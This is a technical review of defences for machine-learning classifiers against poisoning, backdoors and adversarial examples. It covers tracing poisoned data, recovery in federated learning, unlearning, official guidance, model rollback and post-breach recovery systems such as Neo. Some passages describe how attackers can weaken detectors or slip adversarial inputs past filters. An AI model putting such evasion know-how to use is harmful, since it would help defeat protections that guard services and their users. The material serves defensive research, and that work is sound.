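In the first row, the attacker had poisoned 5,000 of the 50,000 images. At these rates, the method would find about 4,945 of them and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones. The 55 it would miss probably matter little. When Shan and colleagues removed the poisoned samples their method had missed in the eyeglasses attack and repeated the attack, its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned samples at random.

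Older defences adapted for the same purpose did well only against simple triggers. One that looks for unusual patterns in a network's activations had a precision of 95.3% for the yellow square but 43.2% for the eyeglasses and 2.1% for the malware backdoor.

Attackers who knew the method could weaken it a little, but only by making their own attack much less successful. In the attack on face recognition, they could add 10,000 harmless samples positioned to blur the line between the groups. Precision then fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%. The method's designers ran these tests themselves, and detectors with similarly strong results have often proved weaker when other people attacked them.

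The method needs the complete training data, the model's weights and at least one input that triggered the fault. It traces only the attack behind that input, so a second, independent backdoor would remain after the clean-up. The defender also needs reliable records of where the data came from to learn who supplied the samples and when. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone crafts an error that leads the investigation to an innocent supplier. They want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

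### Recovery in federated learning

Recovery is harder if the defender never sees the training data. In federated learning, a server trains one shared model using many clients, such as phones or banks, which keep their data private. In each round, the server sends out the current model, each client computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates. A malicious client can poison its data or send a harmful update directly.

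*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) explains why the server often can't just roll back. Methods for detecting malicious clients need many updates, so the attack has usually succeeded by the time they detect those clients, and the server doesn't know in which round it began. The safe remedy is to exclude the malicious clients and retrain from the first round, but then every honest client has to repeat all its work.

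FedRecover avoids most of this work by reusing history. During the original training, the server stores the shared model and every client's update in each round. To recover, it starts a fresh model without the malicious clients and estimates what each honest client would have sent:

ĝ = ḡ + H · (ŵ − w̄)

Here ḡ is the client's old update, w̄ is the old model in that round, ŵ is the new one, and H describes how quickly the client's update changes as the weights change. If a model has a single weight that was 2.0 and is now 1.8, the client's old update was 0.50, and H is 0.4, then the estimated new update is 0.50 + 0.4 × (1.8 − 2.0) = 0.42. For a large network H is far too big to compute, so the server approximates its effect from a few rounds in which it knows both the old and the new updates.

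Errors in these estimates would build up, so the server requests real updates from the clients in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. It also requests them whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. Without those extra requests, a client takes part in about 222 of 2,000 rounds and skips 89% of them. Cao and colleagues measured a saving of 88% in a test on MNIST with 40 malicious clients out of 100. The backdoor worked every time before recovery. Afterwards it worked 1% of the time and the model's error rate was 7%, the same as after complete retraining. Replaying the old updates without correcting them produced a model that did little better than guessing.

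Fine-tuning, which continues training the poisoned model on clean data, needed about 1,000 clean examples to do as well as this method. It did much worse if the mix of classes in those examples differed from that of the original data. Servers in federated learning often have no such examples.

Storing the history takes a lot of space. If a model has a million weights of four bytes each, 100 clients over 2,000 rounds send 800 GB of updates. The archive also creates a privacy risk if somebody later breaks into the server, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

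Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) propose a modified form of rollback, called Crab, in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*. Crab stores only the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most, and keeps updates only from the 70% of clients that contributed most to each of those rounds. This cuts the 800 GB to about 336 GB. Once the server has identified the malicious clients, it calculates how far they had shifted each stored model and restores the latest one in which this shift is no more than 30% of the honest clients' accumulated influence. For example, if the malicious shift was 1, 5 and 12 units after rounds 3, 6 and 9, and the honest influence was 10, 18 and 24 units, the ratios are 10%, 28% and 50%, so the server restores the model from round 6.

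The honest clients then continue training from that model. The server rescales each new update to the length of the corresponding old one, keeping the new update's direction. For example, if the old update had length 2, a new update of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6).

The experiments used 20 clients and 40 training rounds. Crab rolled the model back to between the fifth and seventh rounds when 10% of clients were malicious, and to the second or third when 50% were. It therefore discarded most of the training when the attack was present throughout, even though it was designed to avoid starting again. On MNIST with half the clients malicious, Crab raised the poisoned model's accuracy from 46.69% to 88.11%, compared with 93.28% for complete retraining. The trigger still produced the attacker's label about 10% of the time, but roughly a tenth of the digits belonged to that class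 anyway, so the backdoor had almost no effect.

Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens when the server doesn't go back far enough. Raising the permitted shift from 10% to 30% lowered the recovered model's accuracy only slightly, from 81.33% to 80.48%. At 90%, accuracy was erratic and clearly lower, which they attribute to the restored model already containing the backdoor.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a recovery method that limits storage by using model snapshots and client updates from a fixed-length window. A patient attacker can outlast a shorter window sooner.

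All of these methods depend on knowing which clients to exclude. If the backdoor comes to light only after deployment, the server can trace it from a misclassified input, as Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, demonstrate. The server saves the model and the updates every ten rounds. It then gives each client i the score

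sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

where x is the misclassified input, y the attacker's label, wₜ the saved model, gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ the client's update and αₜ the step size. The score is high if the client's updates made the attacker's label more likely.

An honest client with many genuine examples of that class also scores high. The server therefore computes a second score with a random input in place of x. These honest clients score high on both, while malicious clients score high mainly on the first. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, this method classified all or nearly all clients correctly on five datasets and wrongly flagged at most three honest clients. When Jia and colleagues used only the first score on CIFAR-10, they wrongly flagged at least eight. A method that looks for malicious clients during training classified only 40% of clients correctly in one CIFAR-10 test and none in another.

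### Unlearning instead of rollback

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training samples while keeping everything else the model has learned. It would suit a defender who has found the poisoned samples but has no clean version of the model from before they were added.

One exact method, which Cao and colleagues describe, divides the training data among several smaller models that vote on each answer, so each sample affects only one model. With ten models, the defender retrains a tenth of the system if all the poisoned samples went to one model, but has to retrain everything if they are spread over all ten.

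Approximate methods adjust the existing weights. The forgetting step used in tracing is one of these. It trains the model to give the unwanted samples equal probabilities for every class, while keeping its answers on the rest:

minimise over θ: Σ over D₁ of ℓ(F(x), NULL) + Σ over the other samples of ℓ(F(x), y)

Shan and colleagues use this forgetting step only to test which group is responsible. They found that methods with a mathematical guarantee of forgetting, developed by others for privacy, get rapidly worse as the number of samples to forget grows, and a poisoning attack may involve thousands. Their own step has no such guarantee, so a defender who used it as a repair would have to check that the trigger no longer works, but the attacker may have planted a trigger the defender doesn't know about.

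Vassilev and colleagues list pruning (removing selected parts of the network), retraining and fine-tuning as ways to repair a model with a known backdoor. Retraining from scratch on cleaned data takes the most computation, and researchers use it as the standard for judging the other methods. It is probably the best choice for a small classifier. CIFAR-10 networks take hours to train, so an operator has little reason to accept a weaker repair.

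### Official guidance and law

The NIST taxonomy matches remedies to types of attack. For poisoning, its voluntary recommendations are to clean the training data, control access to it, and keep records that prove its origin and integrity. The taxonomy also presents tracing as an additional layer of defence after an attack.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, pairs attack techniques with countermeasures. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces its entries, one countermeasure is to detect and remove or repair poisoned data to avoid backdoors and harmful drift in the model.

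AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, recommends version control for both data and models, with the ability to roll back, as protection against data poisoning. Versioning the data matters as much as versioning the model, because without it the operator in the malware example couldn't reconstruct which data the classifier had learned from since February.

In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), national cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise operators to make sure they can return to the last known good state if an update causes problems or someone compromises the system.

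In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't prescribe rollback or any other specific technique, though it mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

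## Whether an earlier version resists the same perturbations

An operator who restores an earlier version after an evasion attack hopes that its decision boundary is different enough for the perturbed images to be classified correctly. Little published work tests this directly. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, studied how a service can recover after someone steals its model and knew of no earlier research on the problem. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, knew of only that one study. The two teams share members, and both replaced the stolen model with a newly trained one rather than an earlier version. The case for or against rollback therefore rests mostly on measurements of how well adversarial examples transfer between versions.

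Rolling back to an earlier version of the model could stop some of an attacker's existing adversarial examples from working without making new ones any harder to produce. Resistance to existing examples and resistance to new ones therefore need separate evidence.

### Adversarial examples the attacker already has

Shan and colleagues trained 100 versions of a classifier for each of four tasks: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, identifying types of skin cancer, and recognising the faces of 1,283 people. All the versions for a task had the same architecture and main training data, but each also learned from its own set of computer-generated images, added to make the versions differ. The researchers treated some randomly chosen versions as stolen, used three white-box methods to alter images so that those versions would give a particular wrong answer, and then submitted the altered images to another version.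 On average, the attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on the stolen versions and 86.6% of the time on the other version, before any filtering.

Out of 1,000 attempts, about 972 would work before the replacement and 866 after it. If every example that works on the new version also worked on the old one, about 89% of the attacker's working examples would still work after the replacement.

The researchers chose the versions at random rather than by age, so the result should apply equally to rolling back to an earlier version. Unlike theirs, the versions in a real archive were not trained to be different, so attacks are probably more likely to transfer between them. However, the 86.6% may include attacks computed on several stolen versions at once, which tend to transfer better than attacks computed on one.

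Ordinary retraining often changes little more than the network's random starting parameters and the order of its training images. Ding and colleagues expected versions that differ only in these ways to share most of their adversarial examples, because training on the same data tends to produce similar networks. In the simple case of a linear support vector machine, the versions are identical, because the data alone fix the boundary midway between the closest points of two classes. An adversarial example for one version therefore works on all of them. Neural networks have no such single solution, so Ding and colleagues also ran experiments on CIFAR-10, using sequences of eight versions and an attacker who knew all the earlier ones. Changing the starting parameters or the image order gave less protection than choosing versions specifically for low transfer of adversarial examples between them.

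They also repeated the method of Shan and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Once the attacker knew at least two earlier versions, more than 90% of attacks that had worked on an earlier version also worked on the next. An operator who switches back and forth between a few saved versions could therefore end up worse off if each switch gives the attacker another version to study. Only 7% of attacks carried over to the first replacement that Ding and colleagues selected for low transfer, but an ordinary archive contains no versions selected in this way.

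Transfer also has a direction. If A is the set of all inputs that could fool a version, the share of attacks that carry over from the current version to an earlier one is

size of (A_current ∩ A_earlier) / size of A_current

Suppose 60 perturbations fool the current version, 100 fool the earlier version, and 50 fool both. Then 83% of the perturbations that fool the current version also fool the earlier one, but only 50% of those that fool the earlier version also fool the current one. Rolling back to a less robust version is therefore likely to leave a larger share of an attacker's existing perturbations working than moving forward to a more robust one would.

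### Why some examples survive and others don't

Whether an earlier version resists an adversarial example depends heavily on how far the example lies beyond the current version's boundary. Suppose the current and earlier versions of the linear cat-and-dog classifier both give the cat picture a score of 0.5, and their weights have the same sign at 80% of the 3,072 positions. An attacker who uses the whole budget of 8/255 lowers the current version's score by 0.96. In the earlier version, 80% of the changes push the score down and 20% push it up, so the score falls by 0.6 × 0.96, or 0.58, and this version also answers "dog". An attacker who stops just past the current version's boundary, with changes of about 4.2 brightness levels, lowers the earlier version's score by only 0.30, so the earlier version still answers "cat".

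Shan and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They tried two attacks that are usually weaker than projected gradient descent: SPSA, which works without gradients, and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the classifier as linear. Even when they computed the perturbations on several stolen versions together, fewer than 12% transferred on three of the four tasks, compared with 37% on CIFAR-10. They also limited the probability that the stolen versions assigned to the wrong answer. On each task except CIFAR-10, fewer than 20% of the examples transferred when the limit was 90%. Without a limit, projected gradient descent nearly always pushed the probability to 100%.

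Among adversarial examples that a defender recovers from the query logs, those in which the wrong class scored only slightly higher than the others are the most likely to fail on another version of the model. An attacker who expects a rollback can widen this margin, for instance by raising κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack, but this requires a larger perturbation.

The defender can run the recovered examples through every saved version before restoring one. If none of 30 examples fools a version, the true rate at which examples of that kind fool it is probably below about 10%. The defender should also test the unaltered pictures, since an older version may get some of them wrong without any attack.

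### Saved checkpoints and changes of architecture

Training programs commonly save copies of a network's parameters at intervals. These copies, called checkpoints, are often the earlier versions an operator can roll back to. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training* (2025), Li, He and colleagues used checkpoints to craft adversarial examples. They trained one ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, for 100 passes through the data. At each step of the attack they averaged the gradients from about 40 checkpoints, so that the perturbation had to work on all of them. They preferred checkpoints with a small gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones, because a large gap means the network has begun to memorise its training set. Adding the checkpoints with the largest gaps made the examples transfer less well.

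The attack fooled four other CIFAR-10 networks 99.9% of the time on average, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and any wrong answer counting as success. On ImageNet it succeeded 89.1% of the time against four convolutional networks, but only 33.3% of the time against four vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare them with one another.

Li and colleagues did not test rollback. They used checkpoints to generate the attack, and every target was a different network. But examples computed on a ResNet-18 fooled a GoogLeNet 99.8% of the time, so an earlier checkpoint of the same ResNet-18 is unlikely to resist them. The success rate would probably be lower at the more usual budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, or if the attacker needed a particular wrong answer.

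Differences in training data gave the targets hardly any protection. Li and colleagues trained the attacker's network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and the targets on the other 45,000, and the attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time, or 98.2% when the attacker's training images came from ImageNet instead. An earlier version that differs from the current one mainly in having a few months' less training data is therefore unlikely to resist stored examples.

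Changing the architecture looks more promising, but only if the change is large. The four CIFAR-10 targets had different convolutional designs, and almost every attack succeeded on each of them. Shan and colleagues gave each version its own combination of convolutional design and optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters), and added training intended to reduce transfer. Even so, the service could withstand fewer than two thefts on average before more than 20% of targeted attacks worked on the next version.

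Moving between convolutional networks and transformers did much more. The protection depends on what the attacker expects, though, as the ImageNet results of Li and colleagues show:

| How the attacker computed the examples | Success on convolutional networks | Success on vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 checkpoints, basic method | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| The same, with momentum (each step continues partly in the previous direction) | 95.2% | 53.2% |
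| The same, with momentum and random resizing | 97.4% | 61.0% |
| Checkpoints of ResNet-18 and a small transformer, basic method | 91.1% | 61.8% |

Suppose an operator replaced a convolutional network with a transformer and now rolls back to the convolutional network. In the closest experiment, an attack computed only on checkpoints of a small transformer fooled convolutional networks 40.7% of the time. Rollback might therefore stop more than half of the attacker's existing adversarial examples from working. Far fewer would fail if the attacker had prepared for both designs.

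An intruder who copies the archive of saved versions can use them for the attack that Li and colleagues describe, and also gains white-box access to whichever version the operator restores next. Shan and colleagues assume that the operator keeps only the current model on the server that answers queries and moves the training data to a secure offline machine. Old versions need the same precaution, because restoring a stolen one offers no protection.

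### Making new adversarial examples after the rollback

If a classifier has had no adversarial training, the restored version is about as easy to attack as the one it replaces, because an attacker who has the restored version's parameters can find a new perturbation for almost every picture. An attacker without the parameters can find one by querying the classifier again, which takes about two minutes per CIFAR-10 picture with HopSkipJumpAttack at ten queries a second.

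Adversarially trained versions do resist some attacks, and two versions with similar robust accuracy may resist them on different pictures. A comparison of averages hides this. In 2021 Yan and colleagues drew attention to the same problem in ordinary accuracy and introduced the term negative flip for an input that the old version classified correctly and its replacement gets wrong. Over m test pictures, the rate is

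NF = (1/m) · Σⱼ 1[ŷ_out(xⱼ) = yⱼ and ŷ_in(xⱼ) ≠ yⱼ]

Here ŷ_out is the class predicted by the outgoing version, ŷ_in is the class predicted by its replacement, yⱼ is the correct class, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In a rollback, the outgoing version is the newer one.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacks. A robustness negative flip is a picture on which the outgoing version withstood attack and the replacement does not:

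RNF = (1/m) · Σⱼ 1[ŷ_out(x′ⱼ) = yⱼ and ŷ_in(x″ⱼ) ≠ yⱼ]

The attacker computes x′ⱼ against the version being replaced and x″ⱼ from scratch against the replacement. The rate therefore measures vulnerability to new attacks, not how many stored examples still work.

Angioni and colleagues compared every pair of seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, using 2,000 test pictures and a perturbation budget of 8/255, to measure how many pictures resisted attack on one network but not on its replacement. Even when the replacement was the more robust of the two, this happened to 2.50% to 6.30% of pictures. When it was the less robust, as it may well be in a rollback, the rate was 5.25% to 10.90%. The averages over the 21 pairs in each direction were 4.4% and 7.6%.

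The table shows the effect of rolling back from the most robust of the seven networks (63.30% robust accuracy) to each of the others. The last column uses the same measurements with the two networks' roles reversed.

| Robust accuracy of the restored network | Pictures that lose protection | Pictures that gain protection |
|---|---|---|
| 60.55% | 6.85% | 4.00% |
| 59.35% | 8.95% | 4.95% |
| 59.10% | 7.15% | 2.95% |
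| 58.45% | 9.15% | 4.15% |
| 55.95% | 9.90% | 2.50% |
| 55.85% | 10.90% | 3.25% |

Before the rollback, an attacker could find an adversarial example for 36.70% of the pictures. The restored networks protect between 2.50% and 4.95% of all pictures, or roughly 7% to 13% of those that were vulnerable. For the other vulnerable pictures, about nine in ten, the attacker only has to compute a new perturbation. Each restored network also makes more pictures newly vulnerable than it protects.

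Each rate has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so small differences between rows mean little. The seven networks differ more from one another than successive versions of one service usually would, because they come from separate research groups and have different designs and training methods. Two versions with the same design and nearly the same data would probably agree on more pictures, which would reduce both the losses and the gains.

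Rollback also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The most robust of the seven models is also the most accurate without an attack, with an error rate of 10.31%. Going back from it to one of the others turned correct answers into wrong ones (negative flips) on 4.49% to 6.49% of pictures, and corrected mistakes on only 1.32% to 2.39%. At these rates, a service with a million legitimate queries a day would wrongly answer 44,900 to 64,900 that it would have answered correctly before the rollback. If only 100 queries a day were attacks, these errors would be hard to justify even if the rollback stopped every attack.

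### Training an update to keep the old version's robustness

Negative flips are also a reason operators want to roll back, since users notice when something that used to work stops working. Yan and colleagues proposed positive-congruent training as a remedy. It adds a penalty during training that pulls the new version's class scores towards the old version's, especially on pictures the old version classified correctly.

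Positive-congruent training doesn't account for attacks, and it made adversarially trained networks much less robust when Angioni and colleagues applied it to them. They tested ten CIFAR-10 updates in which the replacement was both more accurate and more robust than the old version. Compared with simply installing the replacement, positive-congruent training lowered the ordinary error rate by an average of 4.62 percentage points. But attacks succeeded on 15.14 points more of the pictures, and robustness negative flips rose by 11.05 points. Using adversarial examples in the same training reduced the damage, but robustness negative flips were still 2.16 points higher than with a plain replacement.

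Their own method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, starts from a replacement that is already robust and fine-tunes it. For each training picture, an attack looks for the perturbed version x′ with the largest value of

γ · L(y, f(x′)) + α · ½‖f(x′) − f_src(x′)‖² + β · 1[ŷ_old(x′) = y] · ½‖f(x′) − f_old(x′)‖²

and training then adjusts the network f to lower that value. The first part is the usual loss on the correct class y. The second keeps f close to f_src, the robust replacement it started from. The third pulls f towards the old version, f_old, but only where the old version gives the right answer to the perturbed picture. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1.

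Suppose the old version gives a perturbed cat picture scores of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and the network in training gives it 2 and 1. The squared distance between the two sets of scores is 1, so with β at 0.4 the third part adds 0.4 × ½ × 1, or 0.2, to the value. If the old version had misclassified this picture, the third part would be zero and would not penalise the network for differing from the old version's mistake.

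On the ten CIFAR-10 updates, the method lowered ordinary negative flips from an average of 2.87% to 1.87%. Robustness negative flips fell only from 4.93% to 4.75%, and attacks succeeded 0.29 percentage points more often than after a plain replacement. The method did better on four ImageNet updates, where robustness negative flips fell from 2.4% to 1.9% and robust accuracy rose. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces the loss of protection but does not fully prevent it. On CIFAR-10 that reduction is so small that the method's main benefit is avoiding ordinary negative flips without the loss of robustness that positive-congruent training causes.

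All the updates tested were improvements. An operator could in principle use the same method in a rollback, by fine-tuning the earlier version to keep whatever robustness the current one has. But that would take several passes through the training data, so the rollback would lose the speed that makes it attractive.

### What rollback can still do

Rollback does restore robustness that an update has reduced. In one test of positive-congruent training, the old version had an ordinary error rate of 15.48% and a robust accuracy of 55.95%. The update lowered the error rate to 5.35% but also lowered robust accuracy to 15.95%. An operator who watched only ordinary accuracy would have considered the update a success. Rolling back would protect about 400 more pictures in every 1,000 against new attacks, but it would bring back the higher error rate.

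To notice such a fall, the operator has to measure robust accuracy before and after every update, on the same pictures and with the same attacks. Counting robustness negative flips also shows which pictures have lost their protection. This matters if some mistakes are much more harmful than others, for example if most of the affected pictures are stop signs.

Rollback can also give the operator time to prepare a better defence when an attacker has a fixed set of inputs. Someone who has printed a thousand stickers, or who uses adversarial images bought from somebody else, may not be able to replace them quickly. Restoring an earlier version helps if a test on recovered examples shows that it resists most of them. The test has to come first because, at the transfer rate that Shan and colleagues measured, an earlier version would stop only about one working example in nine.

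When the adversarial examples are digital files, the operator can often gain the same time without rolling back, by adding the recovered examples to a record of known attacks and rejecting any query that closely matches one, as Blacklight does with past queries. Legitimate users then keep the accuracy of the current version. This works less well for stickers, because every photograph of a sticker is different. In that case, an earlier version that happens to resist the pattern may be the quickest remedy.

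## Replacing a leaked model with a version trained to differ

If an attacker steals a model, the operator needs a replacement that resists the attacker's adversarial examples. An ordinary earlier version seldom does, but the operator can train a new version to have different weaknesses. This usually means reusing the old training data. One skin cancer dataset used in this research contains 10,015 images and took 20 years to assemble, so its owners couldn't collect a new one each time a model was stolen.

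Shan and colleagues call this problem post-breach recovery, and measure success by the number of breaches recoverable. After each theft the owner deploys a new version, and the attacker uses all the stolen versions together to compute targeted adversarial examples for it. The service counts as recovered if no more than 20% of these succeed. If the success rates on four successive replacements were 3%, 9%, 18% and 26%, this number would be 3. Shan and colleagues chose 20% because classifiers for many tasks already misclassify nearly that share of ordinary inputs, and because an attacker would need at least five attempts on average per success. The limit is lenient for an easy task such as CIFAR-10, where their standard network misclassified only 7.9% of clean images.

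### Hidden training data and a filter

Neo, the recovery system that Shan and colleagues built, makes versions differ by adding unrelated pictures to each class. An image generator produces groups of similar-looking faces. One CIFAR-10 version might learn to label a certain group "cat", while the next learns to label the same group "truck". Training minimises

Σ over task pictures of ℓ(F(x), y) + λ · Σ over hidden pictures of ℓ(F(x), l)

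where F is the network, y is a picture's true class, l is the class to which the trainer assigned a hidden picture, and λ sets how much the hidden pictures count. Learning them moves each version's decision boundary in its own way but costs at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures. An extra term in the training keeps the network's internal representations of hidden and real pictures close together, so that an attacker can't simply ignore the part of the network that the hidden pictures changed. The owner keeps the hidden pictures offline with the training data.

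Different hidden pictures don't stop attacks by themselves, since 86.6% of the perturbations still worked on the replacement. Neo therefore depends on a filter. A perturbation computed on a stolen version fits that version unusually well, and even if it also fools the new version, it tends to fit it less well. The filter measures the gap as

Δ(x) = max over leaked versions j of [ ℓ(F_new(x), y) − ℓ(F_j(x), y) ]

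where y is now the class that the new version chose. The loss here is −ln p, with p the probability given to y, so each difference equals ln(p_j / p_new).

Suppose thieves have taken two versions, and an altered cat picture arrives. The new version gives "dog" a probability of 0.45, and the leaked versions give it 0.99 and 0.90. The differences are ln(0.99/0.45), or 0.79, and ln(0.90/0.45), or 0.69, so Δ is the larger, 0.79. For a real dog, the new version might give 0.92 and the leaked ones 0.95 and 0.90, which makes Δ about 0.03. A threshold of 0.3 would separate the two pictures. In practice, the owner sets the threshold so that a chosen share of clean pictures, usually 5%, exceeds it. If the new version correctly labels the altered picture "cat", Δ is negative because the leaked versions give "cat" a low probability, and the filter lets the picture through.

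Shan and colleagues also proved that such a gap must exist in a simplified case, where both versions are linear near the adversarial example and differ only by a constant. If the constant is large, the example doesn't transfer. If it is smaller, the difference in loss exceeds, with high probability, a minimum that grows with the constant.

### How many thefts Neo withstands

After one theft, the filter caught at least 99.3% of adversarial examples at a 5% false positive rate, and at least 98.9% at a 1% rate, on the four tasks Shan and colleagues used to measure transfer.

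Further thefts weaken the filter because an example that has to fool several versions fits each one less closely. For projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, Δ fell from 1.62 with one stolen version to 0.60 with seven. With one, the best-fitting stolen version assigned the wrong answer about five times the probability that the new version did, but with seven, only 1.8 times. Clean pictures had Δ values around zero and below 0.5, so the adversarial examples were now close to them. With seven stolen versions, the filter caught 81% of the adversarial examples. If nearly all of the examples fool the new version, about 19% succeed, just inside the 20% limit.

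| Task | Thefts survived, projected gradient descent | Thefts survived, elastic-net attack | Projected gradient descent after "unlearning" | Best rival method, projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Skin cancer | 7.5 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Faces | 7.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet | 7.5 | 9.7 | 6.2 | 1.3 |

The elastic-net attack, a variant of Carlini and Wagner's, produces examples that fit the leaked versions of the model more closely than those from projected gradient descent, which makes them easier to detect. Larger perturbation budgets also helped the defender, whereas they weaken most defences.

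All these results were measured with the filter allowed to reject 5% of legitimate inputs, which is a lot if attacks are rare. With no false positives on the test pictures, Neo still remained effective through at least four thefts of the model.

Shan and colleagues tried seven adaptive attacks. In the one shown in the table, the attacker makes the stolen versions unlearn the generator's pictures and then trains them on new hidden pictures to try to imitate the next version. This lowered the number of recoverable thefts by up to 1.7, though on skin cancer it raised the number. Randomly deleting 30% of a stolen network's weights and retraining it on a small set of real data reduced the number to about 5.5. Another attack moved each example away from its best fit by just enough to get under the filter's threshold. Fewer than 36% of these examples fooled the new version, and 37% of those got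 past the filter, so at most about 13% succeeded overall. Shan and colleagues expect that somebody could design a stronger adaptive attack, and the record of other detectors supports this.

The filter has to run every leaked version on every input. On one graphics processor, the time to classify a CIFAR-10 image rose from 5 milliseconds before any leak to 35 after seven leaks, and the time for an ImageNet image rose from 13 to 91. At 91 milliseconds each, a single processor could not handle a million queries a day, because they would take more than 25 hours.

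The leaked versions must also stay on the server that answers queries, so someone who breaks in for the first time after seven earlier thefts obtains eight versions at once. The count of thefts never resets for a new attacker, even if the earlier thieves have lost interest.

### Choosing replacements that share fewer weaknesses

Ding and colleagues tried to reduce transfer itself, so that the defence relies less on the filter. They started with a classifier that separates two classes of points on a plane with a straight line. In a simple case, one class lies on the left, the other lies on the right, and the boundary runs vertically between them. Training places the boundary midway between the nearest parts of the two classes, so adding a single hidden point to the right-hand class can tilt it.

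If the boundary tilts clockwise, the model gives the right-hand label to a wedge at the bottom of the left-hand region. An attacker who wants that label can find adversarial examples only in this wedge. If the next version's boundary tilts the other way, that version has its wedge at the top and classifies the bottom wedge correctly, so no adversarial example transfers. Half the time, two randomly chosen hidden points fall on the same side of the middle, so the boundaries tilt the same way and the wedges overlap.

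A third version has to reuse one of the tilts. The owner can shift its boundary to shrink its wedge, but the wedge still lies inside one that the attacker knows. Ding and colleagues worked out an example in which no version in a sequence of four is exposed to more than 17% of the area covered by the earlier wedges. Even in this ideal setting, the limit rises to 40% for a sequence of ten, because each theft leaves the owner less room to make the next version differ.

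Such exact calculations aren't possible for neural networks, so the method for them, optimised hidden training, uses trial and error. The owner first trains an ordinary network and finds pictures whose internal features lie far from the centre of their class. The owner multiplies those features by a number between 1.1 and 1.5 to get a target point further out, then alters 2,000 generated images until the network's features for them match the target, and adds some of them to the class to be protected. Repeating this with different targets produces 50 candidate versions. After each theft, the owner attacks all the stolen versions together, tests the resulting examples on every remaining candidate, and deploys the one they fool least often. This selection is greedy, meaning that it picks the best next version without planning for later ones.

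Training the 50 candidates for CIFAR-10 takes about ten hours on one graphics processor, and about 46 hours for skin cancer. An owner can train them before any theft and then replace a stolen version immediately. Ding and colleagues lacked the resources to test the method on ImageNet.

Within sequences of eight versions, attacks computed on one version succeeded on another 19% of the time on average for CIFAR-10, 13% for skin cancer and 2% for faces. An attacker who combines all the stolen versions does much better, as the CIFAR-10 results show:

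| Stolen versions | Success on the next version | With Neo's filter added | With the filter, using only examples that fool every stolen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 7% | 6% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 51% | 20% | 21% |
| 5 | 61% | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 71% | 25% | 27% |
| 7 | 75.2% | 22.5% | 28% |

By the 20% standard, careful selection alone withstands one theft, and selection with the filter withstands about four. These results cover only attacks that aim at a single protected class. When Ding and colleagues protected three of the ten classes, attacks on the eighth version succeeded 85.75% of the time without the filter and 26.95% with it. An attacker who aims at an unprotected class may succeed even more often.

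The same experiments cast doubt on Neo's figures. When Ding and colleagues chose hidden pictures at random, as Neo does, and added Neo's filter, 56.14% of attacks succeeded on the eighth version. In Neo's original tests, the rate at that point was about 20%. The rerun used different attack settings and protected only one class, which may account for some of the difference. But both studies came from one research group at the University of Chicago, and a result that varies this much between them is a weak basis for promising seven recoveries. Independent tests of either system are hard to find.

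### Repeated attempts

An average success rate of 19% sounds low, but an attacker may be able to try more than once. If five attempts each succeed with probability 0.19 and are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.19)⁵ = 1 − 0.81⁵ ≈ 0.65

The same calculation gives about 50% for the skin cancer rate of 13% and 10% for the face recognition rate of 2%.

Attempts on the same picture are unlikely to be independent. If the new version's boundary is far away in the direction calculated from the stolen versions, five similar perturbations will probably all fail. In the extreme case, 19% of pictures are always vulnerable and the rest never are, so five attempts are no better than one. The chance that at least one of five attempts on a picture succeeds is probably between 19% and 65%. Attempts on five different pictures are closer to independent, so 65% is a better estimate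 for an attacker who needs only one of five forbidden images to get past a content filter.

Failed attempts also leave evidence, because the stolen version labels the altered cat "dog" while its replacement labels it "cat", and Neo already runs both. An operator could suspend an account after the first few such disagreements, although legitimate pictures near a decision boundary would cause some too.

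### What the defender has to notice and keep secret

Both methods start only when the owner knows the model has been stolen. Until then, the attacker can use the deployed version's parameters to craft inputs that fool it. Ding and colleagues think detection is realistic because servers can log access to files, and because the damage from successful attacks may lead investigators back to the model. But an intruder who copies the file quietly and attacks rarely could go unnoticed for months.

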